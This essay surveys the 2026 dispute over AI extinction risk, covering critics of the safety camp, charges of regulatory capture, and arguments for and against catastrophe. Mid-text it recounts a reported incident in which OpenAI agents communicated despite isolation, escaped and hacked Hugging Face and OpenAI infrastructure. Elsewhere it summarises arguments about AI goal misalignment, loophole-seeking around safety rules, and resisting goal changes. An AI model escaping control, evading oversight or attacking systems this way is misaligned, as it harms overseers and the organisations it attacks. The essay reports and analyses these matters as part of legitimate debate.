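Sacks and his co-hosts were right that Coxon disclosed very little. In their episode, which Ciel Voilé's *Coxon, lanceur d'alerte de l'IA ?* (2026) translates into French, they demanded, among other things, that he produce data or internal reports. He had none to offer. When WIRED asked him whether Anthropic was cutting corners, he answered "No, not yet", according to Amuse on X. He resigned over a forecast, so "whistleblower" is the wrong word for him. The forecast has to be judged on evidence that was already public, including the July hack.

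The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, presented the resignation as part of a "premeditated" effort by effective altruists. Its account begins on 21 July, when OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed the hack. Two days later the congressmen Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte introduced bills on AI, and the Review lists Anthropic among both men's largest campaign contributors. On 28 July employees of the leading labs signed an open letter on slowing automated AI development, with help from two nonprofits. In August two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page investigation of the hack. Coxon resigned two weeks later, and Amodei published his essay four days after that.

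At each step the Review lists personal and financial ties. It gives the years people opened accounts on the Effective Altruism Forum, their former employers and donors. It also reports who married whom, who once shared a home with Amodei and who used to date a convicted executive of Bankman-Fried's company. Readers can check most of this, and some of it is wrong. For example, the Review describes Tallinn as leading the Future of Life Institute, but its president is Max Tegmark.

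"Premeditated" is an inference. We would expect the same sequence if people who had long feared that AI would escape its developers' control had simply reacted when some AI agents escaped. The Review doesn't claim that effective altruists staged the hack, on which every later step in its story depends. It also grants that a slowdown might well reduce existential risk, but questions the network's "ultimate motives" without saying what they might be.

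Tracing links is a weak method in a field with so few large funders, because almost any two organisations will share one. DataRepublican, in *I mapped 25+ GB of Effective Altruism material. Here's what I learned*, recounts how people on X traced the funding of nonprofits such as METR and kept finding the label "effective altruism". Someone could trace similar links among the critics. Peter Thiel co-founded both The Stanford Review and Palantir, where Sankar works. Sacks wrote for the Review as a student and later worked with Thiel at PayPal. These links don't show that Sankar, Sacks and the Review planned their charges together.

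President Trump called the warnings a hoax without offering evidence. He first did so while speaking to the All-In Summit over the phone of Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips that AI labs use. The Free Press Journal reports that he then compared fears of AI to the claims of Russian election interference and to his own impeachments, and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong president.

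Thibeau, who directs a military project at the Claremont Institute, a conservative think tank, makes an argument that would support the Defense Department's slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". In *Misanthropic Altruism*, he writes that the machines the government buys must serve the American people, "not some present or future humanity". He wants AI suppliers to disclose the values they train into their models, accept audits, and certify that their systems will carry out lawful orders without an engineer's veto. An army has good reason to worry about equipment that might refuse orders because of its maker's ethics. But mandatory disclosure and audits are close to what AI ethics researchers have long asked for.

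### Testing the charge of regulatory capture

The simplest way for a company to capture regulation is to support a rule with a high fixed cost. A compliance department that costs $20 million a year barely matters to a company that earns billions, but it would ruin most start-ups. A company can also support a requirement that its rivals cannot meet.

Sacks thinks Anthropic is doing the latter. "The ultimate target is open source," Amuse on X quotes him as saying. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so that anyone can download and run them. These developers cannot recall the copies or see how people use them. Any requirement that developers monitor or withdraw their models would therefore rule out open models, even if it never mentioned them. The conservative radio host Erick Erickson, in *The Resurgent Doomers*, adds a commercial motive.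 He says that Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares and spending heavily on chips, wanted Washington to stop its competitors from advancing before Meta's open models caught up.

In his 12 September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei asked the leading companies in democratic countries to coordinate on a slower pace and to let outside evaluators work inside their labs. He also wanted regulation to bind any developer that refused to join, and discussed a government waiver of antitrust law. The waiver deserves suspicion, because antitrust law exists partly to stop competitors from agreeing to hold back.

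On 30 November he published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, with five principles for legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) and InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) describe them:

- Companies must assess the risks of training an advanced model or using it internally, as well as the risks of releasing it.
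- Government agencies or licensed outsiders must test these models, and the government can block unsafe ones.
- Independent evaluators work inside the companies with the same access as employees.
- A company must wait 60 to 90 days before it uses a more capable model to help build later ones.
- The government can stop training or deployment if a model's abilities pass certain thresholds and safeguards have not kept up.

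Amodei still opposes a pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

Small companies would probably escape most of this. In June 2026, Anthropic published a more detailed framework alongside Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, its rules would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations and that either earn more than $500 million in AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. If the autumn proposals keep those thresholds, they would not cover a start-up until it became a very large company. However, Anthropic eventually wants to replace the computing thresholds with ones based on what models can do, because dangerous models will become cheaper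 to train. That change could bring in smaller developers.

The objection about open models is stronger. Even a company as large as Meta could not obey an order to withdraw a model that millions of people had already downloaded. But if the model could help someone make a bioweapon, the inability to withdraw it is an excellent reason to test it before release. So we can't tell whether the burden on open models is unfair without knowing how dangerous they are. Amodei's proposals on China more clearly burden rivals. He wants to block shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to China and cut off Chinese access to foreign data centres. He argues that a larger lead would give American companies room to be careful, though it would also bring them more customers.

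The rules would also apply to Anthropic, and some would be stricter than its own policies. Anthropic now keeps a new frontier model out of research on later models for 14 days, except for safety work, and the law would more than quadruple that wait. The longer wait would matter because, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic's model writes over 80 per cent of the code the company adds to its systems. Anthropic also postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, though no law required it. Amodei called this delay "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

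InfoCom reports two other details that fit badly with a plan to escape scrutiny. States could pass stricter rules than the federal ones, and companies that obeyed the new rules would still be liable for harm under ordinary tort law. A company that wanted protection would normally ask for the opposite. In June 2025, Amodei had also opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*, though he wanted a federal transparency standard that his own company already met.

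A rule can still help a company that it binds, just as the members of a cartel all profit by agreeing to produce less. If every leading lab had to wait 90 days, a lab that was catching up would find it harder to overtake the leader. Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, and one critic joked that Amodei wanted the government to stop self-improving AI just when Google might be achieving it. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video start-up Argil, told his followers that rules suited to labs with many lawyers would let the incumbents shut out newcomers. According to Freedom Bunker, he also pointed out that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who could shut it down.

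Plenty of people with no money at stake support the rules, and many of them want stricter ones. This is some evidence that the rules do more than protect incumbents. In September the congressman Ro Khanna said Amodei's plan didn't go "nearly far enough" and demanded a ban on self-improving AI, with civil and criminal liability, according to The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026). Despite the contributions The Stanford Review lists, Lieu publicly asked Amodei to certify that he could turn his models off. Representative Greg Casar answered the November plan by promoting the bill he and Bernie Sanders had written to ban superintelligence, which would cost Anthropic far more than a waiting period.

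Some people want AI regulation but strongly dislike the safety camp. In *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, Greenwood (2026) compares the camp's researchers to people paid to worry that superintelligent dogs will grow thumbs and fly drones into us. Greenwood prefers the slow, boring process by which aviation experts produced the actual drone rules.

The breadth of support for a law can't settle whether it amounts to regulatory capture. Andreessen could reply that all these people are Baptists, and that Baptists always provide cover for bootleggers, but his theory would then fit a law with broad support as well as a law with none. The text of the law could settle it, because it would show who is exempt, who appoints the regulator and whether an open model can comply. Judging by the legal text so far, the charge of capture is weak with regard to start-ups and much stronger with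 regard to open models.

According to a summary posted with *My interview with @IngrahamAngle last night* (2026), Sacks argues that labs which see a danger can slow down by themselves, without new rules, antitrust waivers or global pacts. Anthropic's six-week delay shows that a company can do this, but it also gave rivals time to gain ground. Amodei answers that a single company abandoning its voluntary commitments could put the public at risk.

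### Campaigns against regulation

Opponents of regulation also have money and organisation, and if companies can capture a regulator by shaping its rules, they can also capture it by blocking them. The Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) describes Sacks as a venture capitalist with extensive investments in AI. Basu reports that in May, after one of Anthropic's models alarmed the White House, officials considered a 90-day review of frontier models before release. Trump weakened the plan after Sacks and industry leaders warned that three months was an eternity in AI.

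Basu also reports that Sacks endorsed a midterm election operation with more than $100 million to spend, partly on punishing candidates who favoured tougher rules. The industry's best-known campaign group is Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections). Its main backers have included a16z and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. In autumn 2026 Brockman backed out of a second donation of $25 million, according to a New York Times report that Shapira lists in *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*. On the other side, the Stanford Review identifies Anthropic as the main funder of Public First, which finances a committee that supports candidates.

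Funding and coordination don't make a claim false. Doctors and charities coordinated their campaigns against smoking, and they were right that it causes cancer. Talking Points Memo's *We Need to Talk about AI, the 'Rationalists' and 'Longtermism'* makes the same point about effective altruism. It calls the popular versions of the movement's ideas absurd and says it is worrying that so many people who warn about AI belong to the movement, but it also says this doesn't show that AI is fine.

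The critics have a fair point about coordination. If three organisations share a funder and a circle of friends, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three unconnected organisations. Agreement among investors who appear on one another's podcasts should be discounted for the same reason.

### Where the two groups of critics agree

Critics on the right and in AI ethics share some targets. Andreessen called AI risk a cult, and in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, Torres (2026) calls effective altruism "a dangerous cult". Torres, a philosopher who has written with Gebru about the ideologies behind the pursuit of AGI, fears that Anthropic's share sale will bring the movement billions of dollars. Both groups also suspect companies that ask for regulation of wanting to write it themselves, and neither wants a small circle in California to decide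 everyone's future.

They disagree about which circle that is. Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, also writes of a cult, but she means the belief across the industry that companies are about to create an all-knowing machine that will solve humanity's problems. Her first example is SpaceX's pitch to investors. Andreessen's essay, which promises every child a tutor with "the machine version of infinite love", fits her description as well as anything by an effective altruist does. He accepts the part of the stereotype that Gebru and Bender most object to, the belief that the excitement about AI is justified, and denies only that such a powerful technology could turn against humanity.

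Their remedies differ even more. DAIR wanted companies to disclose their training data and answer for their products, and AlgorithmWatch's *Position Paper* says existing models already "demand urgent governance". Andreessen wants existing criminal law to deal with misuse and sees rules about bias as a route to censorship. If the right's campaign against the safety camp succeeded completely, AI ethics researchers would also lose many of the regulations they want.

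They also differ over the national interest. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, says in the institute's *Big Tech Enters the War Business* that companies' talk of defending civilisation is "simply a cover" for concentrating power and money, because it lets them present any call for accountability as a threat to the national interest. Sankar complains that effective altruists care too little about Americans in particular, whereas Whittaker complained that people who warn of extinction care too little about the poor and the marginalised, wherever they live.

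## How people worried about extinction describe their own views

Most people in the safety camp would begin an account of their beliefs with an argument about machines, not with effective altruism or rules for start-ups. The argument has no official version, as Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain. They want to reply to critics who say their work will destroy the world, but they can find no single text that unites the camp. They think the closest is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote with Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

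Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited scientists in AI, makes a similar argument with much less certainty. In a talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he says he had known the argument for years but took it seriously only after ChatGPT appeared, when he thought about his children and grandchild. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (July 2024), he answers each group of sceptics in turn.

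### The argument in four premises

Yudkowsky, Soares and Bengio all rely on roughly these premises:

1. AI can come to exceed human abilities.
2. Present training does not reliably set an AI's goals.
3. A more capable agent with other goals can displace people.
4. Competition shortens the time for correcting mistakes.

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that no law of physics keeps silicon minds less capable than biological ones, and that companies expect to profit from building better ones. Kraus (2025) sets out their reasoning in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of their book. Bengio adds that AI could become dangerous without matching every human skill. It would only need to match the best AI researchers, because a company could then have hundreds of thousands of copies work without rest on a successor.

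The premise about goals comes from the way developers make these systems, which Yudkowsky and Soares describe as "grown, not crafted". Engineers use a program to adjust billions of numbers until the model's outputs score well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and nobody can tell from those numbers what the model's goals are. The model may therefore end up pursuing something that merely correlated with high scores during training. Similarly, evolution favoured people who had children, but people ended up with a taste for ice cream.

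Bengio compares an AI looking for loopholes in a safety rule to a company's lawyers looking for loopholes in a tax code. Suppose developers give an AI a goal and a safety rule written in ordinary language. The problem arises when the AI can't easily reach the goal while following the rule on every reading. It then has a reason to search for a reading that fits the rule's wording but defeats its purpose. A very capable AI would be better at this than the lawyers.

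An AI needs no malice to push people aside. The chess program Stockfish protects its queen because losing it makes winning less likely, and Yudkowsky and Soares say it "wants" to win only in that sense. The same reasoning supports Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that AIs with very different goals would pursue many of the same subgoals, such as acquiring resources. MIRI's *The Problem* adds that such an AI would also resist any change to its goal, and that people need the energy and materials it would seek. MIRI asks readers to imagine a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than we do. They would do nearly two centuries of thinking in a week, although slow experiments would hold them back. Bengio says that bargains tend to last only while neither side is confident of defeating the other.

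Bengio says that if countries and companies could coordinate perfectly, nobody would need to solve the alignment problem, because humanity could refuse to build anything it might not control. In practice they are racing, and the open letter that AI company employees signed in July 2026 says each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down. Zvi Mowshowitz counts 1,224 signatures in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The letter asked only for the US government to support work on the tools that would make a coordinated slowdown possible, and did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

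Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques, everyone will die. Bengio concludes only that the danger is plausible enough for governments to demand very strong evidence before they dismiss it. People can accept his conclusion even if they have considerable doubts about the argument. Someone who gives each of the four premises a 60 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, gets a 13 per cent chance that all four are true.

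### Which premise each critic rejects

AI ethics researchers mostly reject the premise about ability. Gebru calls the systems faulty and unreliable, and Bender denies that "AI" names a single flexible intelligence. Bengio answers that only what a machine can do matters, not whether it has "true" intelligence. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most important unsolved problem in mathematics. The proof makes the premise about ability much harder to reject. AI ethics researchers often accept the premise about competition, since they also blame companies for rushing.

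Andreessen rejects the premise about goals when he says AI is only mathematics and code. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* argues more carefully that language models predict text without pursuing any goal, and that the parts of an AI agent that plan and act are ordinary software that engineers can read. The July hack is strong evidence against this, because OpenAI's agents carried out a plan that nobody at OpenAI had written into the software. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart from one another, but they found a way to communicate, got out, and hacked both Hugging Face and OpenAI's own infrastructure, as Singal recounts in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*. OpenAI didn't notice until Hugging Face told it.

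Kraus accepts that AI systems can have goals but doubts they will turn out so badly. AI companies can pause the process, test the results and make changes, whereas evolution had no engineer to do this.

Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, also accepts the claims about AI's abilities, and has argued that we may already have something like AGI. In Mounk's *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, he nevertheless calls extinction by AI "a made-up risk" and ranks it with the chance that aliens land tomorrow. The comparison is weak because companies are spending billions of dollars to develop AI, while none is trying to bring aliens here. Kraus objects more convincingly to the premise about displacement, arguing that intelligence is not the same as power. Better security at biological laboratories would obstruct an AI trying to start a pandemic, and cheap AI monitors could check another system's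 messages for signs of a plot. There might also be billions of other AI agents, some of which would help humans.

Sacks rejects the premise about competition because he thinks a lab that sees a danger can slow down on its own. Others on the right accept that there is a race and conclude that America must win it. Bengio replies that an AI that escaped human control would harm every country, including the one that won the race.

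A subtler objection is that developers may have time to correct mistakes, because they could use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that methods tested on systems too weak to kill us may fail on the first system strong enough to do it. Kraus asks why the change should be so abrupt. He also complains that in their book's long story about a fictional AI called Sable, the world heads into disaster unaware, with no meaningful regulation or real safety testing. Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis when the story begins. Real AI has now reached that point, and the public is far more alarmed than Yudkowsky and Soares imagined. That supports Kraus, though OpenAI's failure to notice its own agents' escape supports Yudkowsky and Soares.

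### The Statement on AI Risk

Most of the camp can agree that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published this one-sentence statement on 30 May 2023. David Krueger, an AI researcher then at Cambridge, had proposed the format. The statement gives no probability, date or policy, so people who disagreed about all three could sign it.

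The signatories included Hinton, Bengio, more than 100 AI professors, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Bill Gates, the philosopher Daniel Dennett and the climate campaigner Bill McKibben also signed. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the center, said that bias, misinformation and cyberattacks were urgent too and that societies can manage several risks at once.

The list of signatories is good evidence that concern about extinction reaches well beyond one movement, but it gives little indication of what they would give up to prevent extinction. Sceptics pointed out at the time that some signatories were still funding or building AI. Häggström, who defends the safety camp, concedes that the heads of the three leading labs give "at least lip service" to safety and then race ahead with development.

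### How likely, and what to do about it

MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90 per cent unless governments respond aggressively and soon. Kraus reports that Yudkowsky once told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that Roose had a 99.5 per cent chance of being killed by AI. Alex Turner, who resigned from Google DeepMind in 2026 over its contract with the Pentagon, gives a figure of 25 per cent in Shapira's *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%*. He thinks technical work on alignment is going better than expected. Hubinger's figure of more than 10 per cent is near the bottom of the range.

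These figures don't all measure the same thing. MIRI's applies if governments do little, Hubinger's covers ten years, and Roose's has no deadline. Even one person's figure can vary a lot. MIRI quotes Hinton as saying he would tell governments 10 per cent within 20 years, and as saying in April 2024 that he actually thought the risk was more than 50 per cent. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's team on aligning superintelligence until he resigned in 2024, once gave a range of 10 to 90 per cent.

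In *Book Review*, his 2025 Astral Codex Ten review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander describes the main division among people worried about extinction. Moderates like him see perhaps a 5 to 30 per cent chance of catastrophe. They want to keep companies honest, help the more responsible ones stay in the race, and learn more before the real danger arrives. MIRI thinks these measures are far too weak for the scale of the danger.

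Alexander attributes much of the difference to how quickly each side expects AI to improve. He expects many competing AIs to improve over years, which would give people a chance to catch bad behaviour early. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a single AI to go from harmless to lethal too fast for anyone to notice. Alexander has argued with them about this and still doesn't understand why they believe it. Sable's sudden leap depends on a technique that Yudkowsky and Soares made up, so they are assuming the rapid change that moderates doubt.

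Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty that bans further AI progress. Inspectors would monitor large collections of AI chips, individuals could own only a few without a licence, and research into cheaper training would be illegal. Member countries would bomb a rogue state's data centres if necessary, even if that state threatened nuclear war. Alexander complains that hostile critics overemphasize the bombing, and argues that arms control always relies on some threat of force. But Yudkowsky and Soares put the threat in their plan, and someone who thinks the danger from AI is small has good reason to find it alarming.

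### Working at an AI company

People in the camp quarrel most bitterly over whether to work at AI companies. Holly Elmore, who directs the campaign group PauseAI US and puts her p(doom) at 50 to 60 per cent, called Joe Carlsmith a sellout after he joined Anthropic. "You don't get to be serious about safety and work at Anthropic," she says in Shapira's *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*. She compares AI development to a speeding train without brakes, and distrusts anyone who doesn't want to stop it before deciding where to go.

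Elmore also objects on democratic grounds. She says safety staff at Anthropic talk about reaching a new era safely but not about who will control it, and she calls the result a coup against everyone on Earth. DAIR made much the same complaint about technology executives. Elmore adds that some people in the camp own shares in AI companies and hope those companies win. That may be true of some of them, but the argument is as weak as Andreessen's rule about salaries, because it doesn't show that their reasons for staying are bad.

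In autumn 2026 Alexander gave those reasons in a post against what he calls SURA ("stop unilaterally and raise awareness"), the view that worried companies, employees and countries must stop even if their rivals don't. Mowshowitz summarises and attacks the post in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. Alexander supports a global pause but expects that it probably won't happen. If it doesn't, he argues, our survival may depend on how many people inside the leading companies take alignment seriously, and the race will go on without them if they all resign.

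Mowshowitz replies that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue. He also thinks resigning in public obviously works, and Coxon's post is good evidence, since it reached more people than years of technical papers had. But only people who took the job can resign from it, and a resignation gets attention partly because it is rare.

The industry's history also counts against Alexander's argument. In *The Singularity Paradox*, Alberto describes how people founded OpenAI to keep DeepMind from winning, then Anthropic to keep OpenAI from winning, then xAI to keep Anthropic from winning. Each group of founders thought the world would be safer with them in the race, but each added another competitor. Alexander's argument is more convincing for someone who joins a safety team than for someone who starts another lab.

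Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with roots in effective altruism, takes a middle position. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, he wants employees to object loudly and sometimes to quit. He also attacks a draft federal bill that Anthropic had quietly circulated. Under the bill, an order to halt the training of a dangerous model would expire after 45 days unless the government proved its whole case again. His criticism is some evidence against the Stanford Review's suspicion that effective altruists are running a coordinated campaign on Anthropic's behalf.

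### Alexander's letter to Pinker

Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) reproduces a passage in which Pinker, the Harvard psychologist, wrote that the camp shares "a bad epistemic habit (not to mention membership)" with parts of effective altruism. He meant that its members start from a few assumptions and pile one dubious step on another. He added that effective altruism had gone from preventing malaria to dreaming of a galaxy full of uploaded minds.

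In September 2026, Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate because he was annoyed by Pinker's posts on social media. Pinker declined in an open letter in Quillette. According to *哈佛大学心理学家*, on the Chinese technology site IT之家, he admitted that he had underestimated how capable language models would become and how recklessly companies would release them. He takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unconstrained AI agents seriously, and wants careful engineering, independent oversight and legal liability. But he thinks people who tell stories of doom confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate.

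After Pinker denied making personal attacks and apologised for any offence, Alexander replied with a letter of his own. He called Pinker's public writing on the subject "dishonorable" and said he would like to read it back to him on a stage, sentence by sentence.

The letter's early pages mostly address Pinker's claim that intelligence is not a single quantity that can keep rising past the human level. Pinker holds that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others. Alexander answers that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, whatever the philosophical difficulties. He cites Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, who found that one underlying factor explains about 80 per cent of the variation in AI models' benchmark scores. He also recalls a 2017 parody that "proved" machines can never be larger than people because size has many dimensions, even though a cruise ship is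 bigger than a person.

Pinker's record on this point is poor. In 2022, when GPT-3 couldn't reliably add one trophy to two, he doubted that larger models would fix such failures. GPT-4 could do that sum, and Alexander says an internal OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics.

However, Pinker also argues that any mind can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. It is therefore reasonable to doubt how quickly a superintelligence could invent weapons, and the cruise ship example doesn't address that doubt. His complaint about domination is weaker. He once mocked the idea that an intelligent tool would develop an "alpha-male lust for domination", and commenters on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* replied that he had missed instrumental convergence, which doesn't require such a lust.

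Alexander's and Pinker's proposals are more similar than their tone suggests. Alexander, who in June put the chance of extinction at 20 per cent, wants better safety research and an international agreement to slow AI down. The independent overseers Pinker proposes could enforce such an agreement, though he would need more persuading that we need one.

### What the camp calls unfair

Häggström's main complaint is that the hostility comes mostly from one side. When he planned his 2024 essay, he expected to find each side telling the other to be quiet, but he found that nearly all such calls came from the AI ethics side. The safety researchers he spoke to objected to being told that their own concern was harmful and that they should stop discussing it, but they almost never objected to ethicists' work.

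He also accuses Gebru and Torres of quoting Hinton dishonestly. Hinton had ranked machines replacing humanity as a greater threat than bias and discrimination, but he said in the same sentence that these present harms "need to be confronted urgently". Gebru and Torres cut the last 14 words of the sentence, including that phrase, which makes Hinton sound indifferent to present harms.

Häggström adds that ethicists who dismiss existential risk rarely explain which step of the argument is wrong. He suggests, while labelling this as speculation, that people who see society as a conflict between privileged and marginalised groups find it hard to think about a danger that would kill everyone alike. But he and Alexander resent this kind of psychological argument when critics use it on them.

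Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, a sympathetic article from April 2026, gives some support to the stereotype. It describes a protest outside Anthropic's office that March, which drew at most a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white. For years, researchers had preferred long blog posts and private meetings to public campaigning, partly because they feared that publicity would start a race to superintelligence. The fear was reasonable, since Bostrom's *Superintelligence* helped to inspire the founding of OpenAI. But the secrecy made outsiders suspicious. In a survey of 17 prominent safety experts, many also considered their field too insular and too theoretical.

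Transformer also reports that on 10 April someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had written about existential risk and had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence. Many people outside the movement cheered the attack online, some out of anger at billionaires rather than fear of extinction.

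The article recommends that the movement take up the worries most people already have, such as lost jobs and mass surveillance. Safety advocates had long hesitated because they feared these issues would push extinction out of new laws. Häggström is right that his colleagues seldom tell ethicists to be quiet, but some evidently saw the two causes as rivals.

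## Whether AI safety research is mainly about extinction and control

According to the stereotype, AI safety is mainly about extinction, the danger lies in failing to align or control a machine, and the problem is technical. The part about extinction is nearly true of the safety camp by definition, since its members share a worry about catastrophe. It need not be true of the research called AI safety, since many people outside the camp also do such research.

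### Two fields that seldom write together

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured how separate safety and ethics research are. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They kept the 6,442 that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords and that a language model then judged to be mainly about safety or ethics.

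They labelled these papers by counting keywords. Of the papers, 44.6 per cent matched only safety keywords ("pure" safety), 45.9 per cent matched only ethics keywords ("pure" ethics), and 9.5 per cent matched both (mixed).

They labelled each author in the same way, by pooling the scores of that author's papers, and then looked at who had written with whom. Their main result is a figure for homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla work on safety, and Dev, Ella and Femi work on ethics. Ana has written with Ben and Carla, Dev has written with Ella and Femi, and Carla has also written with Dev. Four of these five partnerships are within a field, so homophily is 80 per cent. Roytburg and Miller found homophily of 83.1 per cent, compared with the roughly 50 per cent expected if safety and ethics authors had chosen co-authors at random.

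However, this figure seems to leave out many of the people who connect the fields. Of the 4,564 authors in the network, each with at least two papers, 51 per cent are mixed, 27 per cent are pure safety and 22 per cent are pure ethics. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5 per cent of safety researchers' collaborations are with other safety researchers, and 68.2 per cent of ethics researchers' collaborations are with other ethics researchers. Both shares are below 83.1 per cent because a partnership across the fields counts against each field separately. In the example, it lowers each field's own figure to two in three. The same arithmetic turns 73.5 and 68.2 into exactly 83.1, but only if there are just two groups. So if Gita had published on both subjects and written with both Ana and Dev, she would link the fields without affecting the result.

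The label "mixed" would apply even to someone with nine safety papers and one on fairness, though, so we can't conclude that half of these authors divide their time between the fields.

Another measure from the same study makes the gap look smaller. A chain of at most five co-authorships connects 16.9 per cent of pairs made up of one safety author and one ethics author, compared with the 21.5 per cent expected if the labels had nothing to do with who works with whom. But ethics authors are even less connected to one another, with such a chain linking only 15 per cent of their pairs.

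These findings don't show how many safety papers are about extinction, because the safety keywords include "interpretability", "human feedback", "testing" and "validation" as well as "existential risk" and "loss of control". A paper about keeping a model accurate when its data change can count as safety even if its authors have never thought about extinction. The study also can't test whether safety researchers see only technical problems, because its instructions to the language model defined safety as "the technical challenges" of making advanced systems reliable and put governance under ethics.

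### What should count as AI safety

In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) propose a much broader definition, under which a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. Work on bias, privacy, misinformation and the private concentration of power would therefore count, along with work on AI-assisted terrorism and rogue AI.

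Harding and Kirk-Giannini distinguish the concept of AI safety that researchers think they use from the one that actually guides them. Many safety researchers would probably accept the broad definition. Dario Amodei and several colleagues came close to it in 2016, when their early technical agenda for the field described its subject as unintended and harmful behaviour by badly designed AI. But in practice, Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue, researchers and institutions often treat a topic as central only if it concerns catastrophes that future systems might cause. This boundary affects who works together, which projects get funding, and whom governments consult as experts. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would rather judge every attempt to reduce harm on its merits.

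Defining AI safety as all work against harm from AI doesn't refute the stereotype. Under that definition the field obviously isn't mainly about extinction, but a critic can redirect the charge at the people who fear extinction. People with a shared aim also don't always belong to the same field. Fire inspectors and vaccine researchers both prevent deaths, but they have little reason to attend one another's conferences. Bias and misaligned goals are more closely related, because researchers often study them in the same models, and a developer who cannot stop a chatbot from stereotyping people has some reason to worry about giving it more independence. These connections are a good argument for cooperation between the people who work on each problem.

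Safety engineers had a settled meaning for "safe" before either DAIR's camp or MIRI's existed. They call a system safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to health, property or the environment. Fearnley and Habli (2025) argue in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* that people who discuss AI have since stretched the word to cover systemic injustice, existential risk and milder harms, such as those to mental wellbeing.

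### What the papers are about

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed the research itself. They searched two scholarly databases for papers on AI that used words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and followed citations from eleven influential works. They closed the search on 1 November 2023 and kept 383 of the more than 2,700 papers they screened.

The review sorted these papers into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, meaning mislabelled, corrupted or unusual data that cause a model to fail. The next largest dealt with a lack of monitoring, including the difficulty of seeing how a model reaches its answers. The smallest group, "undesirable behaviour", included the papers on existential risk. It also included mathematical work on whether a rational agent would let people correct it, or would tamper with its own reward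 signal. In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, an article about the review, Kasirzadeh (2025) writes that "only a very small fraction" of the papers dealt explicitly with extinction. Roughly two-thirds of the papers proposed or tested concrete techniques.

This is good evidence of how the phrase "AI safety" is used, but weaker evidence about the safety camp. A search for "robust" picks up papers by statisticians who want a classifier to tolerate bad data, and few of them would consider themselves part of any camp. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh did exclude papers that stated no need for safe AI, but they also left out most preprints and everything on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two websites where people who fear extinction publish much of their work. Their search ended less than a year after ChatGPT's release.

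Silva's count of conference papers, which runs to 2025, used a much narrower definition of safety. Even so, few of the 2,182 safety papers were mainly about a catastrophe. Their main topics were:

| Main topic | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|
| Interpretability: working out what happens inside a model | 35% |
| Red-teaming: attacking a model to find its weaknesses | 19% |
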